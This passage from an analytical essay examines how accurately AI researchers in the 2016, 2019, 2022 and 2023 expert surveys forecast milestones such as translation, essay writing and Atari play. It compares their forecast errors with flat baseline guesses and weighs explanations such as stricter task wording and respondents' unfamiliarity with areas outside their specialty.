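He tested the idea with the ChatGPT tasks, which nobody had achieved when the survey went out, so the question about them was not a trick. Respondents still put them years away. But the question was about feasibility, and a lab that released ChatGPT in November could have built it within a year of June. By the survey's definition, the correct answer was already zero years, and a respondent who knew what the labs were doing would have faced the same puzzle as with poker.

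The 2019 survey is a clearer test because it asked when a milestone would be publicly achieved. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities form expected a machine to win at Atari in four years, but Agent57 beat the human benchmark about six months after the survey. This is only one disputed task, but it suggests that respondents can miss an imminent result even when asked about public achievement.

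Respondents' stricter reading of the tasks probably still contributed. That would fit with the 2023 forecast for the essay, which apparently moved to a later date even though millions of students had ChatGPT by then. If respondents in 2022 were imagining a more demanding version of each task, it is fairer to judge their forecasts by the strict verdicts, and by those they did well.

### Unfamiliar tasks and different people

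Most respondents were forecasting work outside their own specialty. If they knew little about it, their forecasts should vary widely, order the tasks poorly, and be influenced more by famous products than by research papers.

In 2019, 11 people estimated the chance of a machine-made Top 40 song within ten years at anywhere from 10% to 95%. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. The forecast dates for most language tasks hardly changed after GPT-3, but apparently moved earlier in the first survey after ChatGPT.

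This evidence is indirect, because a specialist might have made the same mistakes. Someone could check this with the anonymised 2023 answers, which AI Impacts has published, because the survey asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest. If translation researchers forecast the timing of translation no better than roboticists did, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for the mistakes.

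Differences between the samples probably explain little of the change in answers. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences as the 2016 survey and had a similar response rate (17%, compared with 21% in 2016). In 2023, authors from the four added venues answered similarly to authors from the original two.

Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 2016 respondents and found that the same people's forecasts can shift as much as those of a new group. Ten people who had forecast translation moved their aggregate date from 2024 to 2029. Seven moved the date for the essay from 2026 to 2034, while eight moved the date for reading aloud from 2029 to 2026. The harder wording may account for some of the later dates, and the aggregate forecasts of groups this small can shift by chance.

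### How much of the 2016 accuracy was skill?

The 2016 respondents' dates were only slightly more accurate than giving the same answer for every task. On the ten milestones met on the lenient reading, the respondents missed by 1.8 years on average, while answering "ten years" to all of them would have missed by 1.9. In 2022 the respondents missed by 3.5 years, while a flat answer of five years would have missed by 2.9.

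The 2016 respondents showed almost no skill at predicting the relative timing of these ten tasks, though they did expect writing a novel and translating a newly discovered language to come much later.

It is harder to say whether the researchers surveyed in 2016 deserve credit for choosing about ten years for the remaining tasks, rather than five or thirty. Language models resolved many of these forecasts together, so the forecasts were closer to one guess than to ten. The 2022 survey is the best available evidence on whether that guess reflected skill or luck, and it suggests luck. If researchers in 2016 had understood what would make these tasks possible, researchers in 2022 should have noticed that most of it already existed.

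This check is not decisive, because the 2022 group included only about 45 of the original respondents and may have been answering a stricter question. If the question is read strictly, the 2022 dates have held up better so far than the 2016 ones, but most fall in 2027 or later and so have had little chance to fail.
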